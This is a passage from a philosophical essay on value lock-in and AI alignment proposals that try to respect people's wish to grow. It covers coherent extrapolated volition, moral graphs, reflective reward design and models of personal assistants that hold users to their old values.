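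MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have started a process of value lock-in. The liberal values in their constitution have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders may have shaped the very distant future. Many people would be glad of this, but it would still be a lock-in.

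Each extension can look sensible at the time. Whatever a government values, staying in power helps it protect that value, so it can always find a reason to stay a little longer. An expiry date helps only if the people who benefit from an arrangement can't extend it on their own. Terms also shouldn't get longer with each renewal, and the arrangement should end unless people vote to continue it. Even these rules might fail if a government had 20 years of uncontested power to rewrite them.

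### Locking in openness

A permanent ban on locking in values could prevent all this, and Ben could impose one by telling his machines to protect free discussion. A successful ban would itself be a lock-in. MacAskill describes a similar "lock-in paradox", in which society needs to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

A ban still has a point despite the paradox, since society could reach many different values under it. But a person's wish to grow does not usually support keeping the ban forever. In the model, the gains from reflection run out while the yearly losses continue, so she should eventually stop unless h is zero.

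Permanent openness could be best for someone who valued open debate for its own sake, and who preferred endless debate, with all its risks, to the best settled future that reflection could reach. Some philosophers may have this preference. Their reason would then be a first-order love of debate rather than a wish to find better values. A woman who wanted her great-grandmother's prayers to last forever could fairly object that they were locking in what they loved at her expense.

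A commenter on Dai's post considers a limit on openness instead. Society could commit never to adopt values that people in 2026 would hate, on the theory that such a large change would probably mean an extreme ideology had taken over. But the commenter admits that past civilisations with the same idea might have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands. The limit would protect the leader's concern for animals, but also any faults in present values that she and everyone else fail to see. It might also exclude the values of Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self.

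A better arrangement might keep debate open by default but let people end it after long reflection. It would be hard to decide how much agreement to require. If a bare majority were enough, people could end the debate during a single decade when many were frightened. If ending it required near-unanimity, Hanson's small group could keep it going forever, even if almost everyone else had reflected for centuries and wanted to stop.

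## Proposals that appeal to people's wish to become better

Society could try to predict where people's reflection would lead and act on the prediction, instead of waiting centuries for them to reflect. It could also ask people today which values are wiser, or build AI assistants that help their users think. All of these proposals rely on people wanting to be better, and somebody has to decide what "better" means.

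### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the first superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition has four main clauses about how people would have to change.

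The first clause, "if we knew more", corrects factual mistakes like Fred's. Most people want this at least sometimes, because facts help them get what they already want. But the clause applies to everyone, including a zealot who would rather not learn that his teacher is a fraud.

The clause "thought faster" gives people more time to think and more intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. The clause also applies to everyone, whether or not they wish to be cleverer. The extra thinking seems harmless in this example, but enough of it could turn a person into something like Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self.

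"Were more the people we wished we were" is the clause that relies on people's own meta-preferences. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Fred is more like the smoker than the philosophy student, because he knows which desire he wants to lose. The clause also covers meta-preferences for keeping one's current values, so a nun who wishes her obedience were unshakeable would become more obedient.

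With the phrase "had grown up farther together", Yudkowsky includes the influence of other people, because he does not want to predict what someone would think after years alone in a padded cell. Ben might welcome this, since his critics can show him things he has missed, but a hermit might not. The AI might also leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash television, so the proposal needs a way to determine which influences are good for people.

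Three of the four clauses therefore apply to people whether or not they want them. A later clause gives their wishes more control by having the AI extrapolate "as we wish that extrapolated", so it would count only the desires that Fred would want it to count. Ben could presumably ask it to ignore anything he would pick up from the novel that turns readers into egoists. But a zealot could also ask it to ignore anything he would think after losing his faith, and it is hard to see how the AI could do that and still work out what he would want if he knew more.

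### People who would rather not change

Extrapolation doesn't change anyone's mind, so the nun could keep her vow while the AI predicted what a different version of her would want. She might still object that the future was being shaped by the wishes of someone she never wanted to become. Yudkowsky thinks people should not treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's deeper wishes over his protests. But Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions.

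One of these precautions concerns "distance", his term for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self. Very distant selves would have more power to prevent things than to start them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them. This rule would give Ben some protection from alien values he can't score.

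Humanity could also reject the whole plan of acting on extrapolated volitions. If people's extrapolated volitions were against it, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down. But the nun's refusal today would not be enough, because she would still have to refuse after the extrapolation.

The rules for combining volitions could also favour people with settled views. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, and a wish would count for more if people supported it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Someone unsure what kind of person to become would be harder to extrapolate and might have less influence than a zealot. However, the AI would leave options open where it could not predict humanity's choices. Later in the document, Yudkowsky has second thoughts about building these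 rules into the starting program, because the rules might make it too hard for people to replace them with better ones.

### Whether a forecast is enough, and whether people would agree

Even an accurate forecast would not satisfy the philosophy student, who wants to do the thinking herself. But Yudkowsky called the proposal an "initial dynamic", meaning that the AI would use its forecast to work out what humanity wanted in its place, not to run people's lives. The answer might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. If it were a small set of background rules, the student could still think for herself and change her mind.

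He also wanted the process to allow for moral growth. People today are shocked that Americans once treated segregated buses as normal, and he suggested that people may one day be equally shocked that we kept chimpanzees in cages. An anti-realist can want to avoid regrets like these without thinking there is a moral truth behind them.

But the proposal gives clear instructions only if people's extrapolated wishes agree. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on how to direct a superintelligent successor, calls the proposal's assumptions about convergence and coherence "rather strong". Yudkowsky wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

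If reflection left people divided, the kind of trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill favour in *Convergence and Compromise* might still help. Suppose half of humanity came to want as many happy creatures as possible and the other half wanted wild landscapes left alone. The two halves would agree on very little that an AI could do everywhere, but if they divided up the stars, each could get most of what it wanted.

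Yudkowsky was wary of making compromise compulsory at every level. He thought he would like to live in a world where people had to compromise on rules but not on the rules for making rules. If every change to the system needed a compromise, people might never be able to drop that requirement, even if nearly everyone came to dislike it. A compromise made before people reflect could therefore frustrate a wish to grow, because it would fix each group's share according to its power and values at the time.

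### Asking people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked people about wisdom directly. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open, which is merely instrumental, but may also look for a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which expresses a value.

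The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. An interviewer based on the language model GPT-4 asked participants what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and turned their replies into "values cards", each listing what a person with a particular value pays attention to.

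Klingefjord and colleagues then built a "moral graph", a network in which arrows lead from some values to wiser ones. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. For example, the new value might clarify what was important about the old one or balance it with other concerns. To find the arrows, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether those people had become wiser. They added an arrow if a majority said yes.

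The process took most people about 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The arrows were consistent except for one small cycle. Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. When shown their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% of participants thought their value's position was fair.

The graph also seemed to give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among women who said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". Klingefjord and colleagues ranked values with PageRank, a web search method that gives a vote more weight if it comes through a value that is itself strongly supported. As more people took part, informed autonomy rose to the top of this ranking, although it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The result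 is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

These results are weaker evidence than they might seem for premise 2 of the argument from wanting to grow. Participants judged whether a character in a story had become wiser. They did not say that they wanted their own values to change, or that the future should follow their later values instead of their present ones. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding partly to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories about the same changes in reverse.

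Their definition of "wiser" also covers only some kinds of growth. They tried to exclude "shifts in focus", in which someone decides that something fundamentally different is important. This should rule out an altruist who becomes an egoist, but it might also rule out a man who begins to care about animals for the first time. The definition suits Omar, who wants to know when kindness should come before honesty, better than it suits someone who hopes to acquire values unlike her present ones.

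Nobody had to give up a value to take part, but an AI trained on the graph would follow the winning value for each context. The interviewer also changed how people expressed their convictions. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. Alongside conservative positions on abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues listed the criterion of whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. People on both sides could accept that criterion, but it leaves out the belief that abortion kills a child, which may be what a participant cares about most. The researchers can reply that people who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else. But those participants were rating the values they had submitted and voted for, and might have been less satisfied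 with the advice a chatbot later gave.

Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this approach to coherent extrapolated volition because people can inspect a moral graph and trace each winning value back to what participants said. They hope that a superintelligent AI could later propose new values and arrows for people to check. This would give people more control than a forecast they couldn't inspect, though perhaps not much more if the AI were very good at writing persuasive stories.

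In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), including some of the same researchers, later applied the idea to whole institutions. The paper describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" on a social media platform, "daily active users" for the company and then revenue for investors. To prevent this, it proposes "thick models of value", which specify what form a value can take without choosing its content, much as a grammar allows many different sentences. It describes the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

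### Preferences and good assistants

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking of outcomes does not record. People may also have no settled preference between two very different options, and their preferences change over time.

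An AI can handle some of these changes easily. If a woman's preferences change because she learns a fact, the AI can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But if she practises an art until she loves it, or adopts a new way of life, her later preferences are not better informed than her earlier ones in the same sense, so the AI can't decide which to serve by asking which are better informed. Ben's scores have a similar weakness, since they do not record which changes he would accept.

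This suggests that an AI would need to know much more about Ben than his scores. It doesn't refute premise 1, because an anti-realist can include people's values and reasons among the attitudes that give them reasons to act.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards for what a good assistant does. A good assistant admits that it may not know what a person values, and does not pretend that every hard choice has a best answer. It lets people's values "grow and change" through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection and choice, without manipulating or restricting them. They also think everyone with a stake should help negotiate these standards.

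That would suit Ben, but Dina might want an assistant that restricts her. She could ask it to argue her back into her ideals whenever she began to lose them. Her later self might then complain that it was obstructing her growth, and the ideal of a good assistant does not clearly settle which self it should obey. People in a monastery would also probably write different standards from people in a philosophy department. The two groups could negotiate rules that both accept, but the rules would depend on who took part and how much bargaining power they had.

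### Helping people work out what they mean

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps individual users reflect. In the first study, 21 participants at the University of Waterloo looked at examples of a computer-controlled character gathering apples near other characters' orchards, and said whether it was behaving respectfully and why. A language model then suggested which features of the character's behaviour they might be relying on and others they might consider. Participants could revise their answers before the system tried to predict their judgments of new cases.

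Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. The system's predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should endanger in an emergency. Accuracy was 65% with the conversation and 53% without it, but a simple neural network trained for each person on 30 of their judgments reached 79%. The reflective system had only six examples per person, so it may be most useful when people have little time.

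The interviews suggest that the conversations changed some people's definitions as well as uncovering existing ones. Several participants broadened their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. They may have endorsed these changes on reflection, or they may have adopted the suggestions because they were easy to agree with. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations, because participants made the test judgments after talking to the system. If the system had talked them into a new definition, that would also have made their judgments easier to predict.

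People who didn't want to change could ignore the suggestions. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, revised their first answers. Participants didn't have to accept anyone else's definition of respect, which is easier to arrange for a game about apples than for laws that everyone has to share.

### Assistants that hold users to their old values

An assistant that knows its user well could also discourage growth. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates it gradually. Users adapt as society changes, but their assistants keep pulling them back towards the values on record.

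For a single user in a steadily changing society, the model implies that the user's values end up behind by:

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

- **v** is how fast society changes.
- **w** is how fast the user would adapt on her own.
- **α** (alpha) is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record.
- **λ** (lambda) is how fast the assistant updates that record.

With v at 0.002 and w at 0.05, she would be 0.04 units behind without an assistant. If the strength of the assistant's pull (α) and the rate at which it updates its record (λ) are both 0.1, the gap doubles to 0.08. Raising α to 0.5 makes the gap 0.24, six times what it would be without an assistant. If α stays at 0.1 and λ rises to 0.5 instead, the gap is only 0.048.

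Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". The user trusts the assistant because it agrees with her, so she keeps relying on it even when both are out of date. If institutions follow public opinion, they change more slowly too, and the whole society changes less than it otherwise would.

These results come from equations and simulations, not from data on real users. In the model, whatever direction society moves in also counts as the right one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful adaptation from harmful drift, and that a strong attachment to old values could protect people if, for example, society began to abandon human rights. An anti-realist has a further reason for caution. Ben wants to reach the values he would accept after reflection, which may not be the ones that help him fit in. An assistant would frustrate his wish to grow if it pulled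 him back from a conclusion he had reached by argument, but it might help him if it made him better able to resist a passing fashion.

One of their remedies is to have the assistant pull less when its user falls further behind society, and update its record faster. Dina would need the opposite, because her assistant would stop helping her keep her ideals as her neighbours abandoned them. Letting users choose how strongly their assistants hold them to their present values would suit both Dina and Ben. But Carroll and colleagues' work on changing preferences suggests that someone whose assistant has held her to the same values for years may ask it to continue.

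AI developers also publish principles for how their systems should behave. Tomašev and colleagues quote Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which contrasts clear rules with judgment that "can adapt to novel situations and weigh competing considerations". They think favouring judgment should, in principle, make it easier to cope with changing circumstances. But flexible judgment could still express one company's idea of a good life. When the researchers added developers' values to their model, those values pulled distinct subcultures towards a common centre, even if users had little influence on each other.

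### Whose idea of "better"?

A critic could say that all these proposals tacitly depend on their designers' ideals. One designer would send Fred to study cognitive biases before asking him again what he wanted, and another would send him to church. Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about economists who correct people's preferences for bias or missing information, since somebody has to decide what counts as full information or a distorted choice. But one of their own examples is open to the same complaint. In it, an assistant concludes that a user asking about health means "vitality and joy" rather than "longevity optimization", though some people do want to live as long as possible.

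Yudkowsky replies that the programmers of a superintelligence are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that humanity's volition could rewrite whatever they got wrong. But he accepts that they have to choose the starting point. Different starting points might lead to different results, each of which humanity would approve of once it got there. Humanity's later approval would then be weak evidence that the programmers had chosen well, for the same reason that a paperclip-maker's gratitude does not justify the procedure that produced it.

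Edelman and colleagues' account of improvement offers a better reply. They judge a change in someone's values from that person's point of view. A new value can be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains how two conflicting values fit together. Omar might realise, for example, that he cares about both honesty and tact because he respects the people he talks to, and this might help him see when each should come first. The designers supply a general idea of what improvement looks like, but Omar supplies the values and decides whether the change is an improvement. An anti-realist can accept this account because it does not require any moral truth.

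The reply does not make the designers neutral, because they still decide that correcting omissions and reconciling conflicts count as improvements. The nun may think faithfulness matters more than either, and she can reasonably ask to be left out. A chatbot that only makes suggestions can easily respect that request. A superintelligence that acts for all of humanity can leave her mind alone, but she would still have to live in the world it made.

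Following a person's own idea of improvement too faithfully is also risky. Huck Finn thought that a better boy would turn Jim in. If he asked an AI to help him become a better boy, a designer who added a rule against helping him turn Jim in would be using her own values rather than his. An anti-realist designer can add this rule without claiming to be neutral, because she cares about Jim's freedom and Jim has wishes too. She would be bringing in her ideals covertly only if she told Huck that the rule was what he had really wanted.
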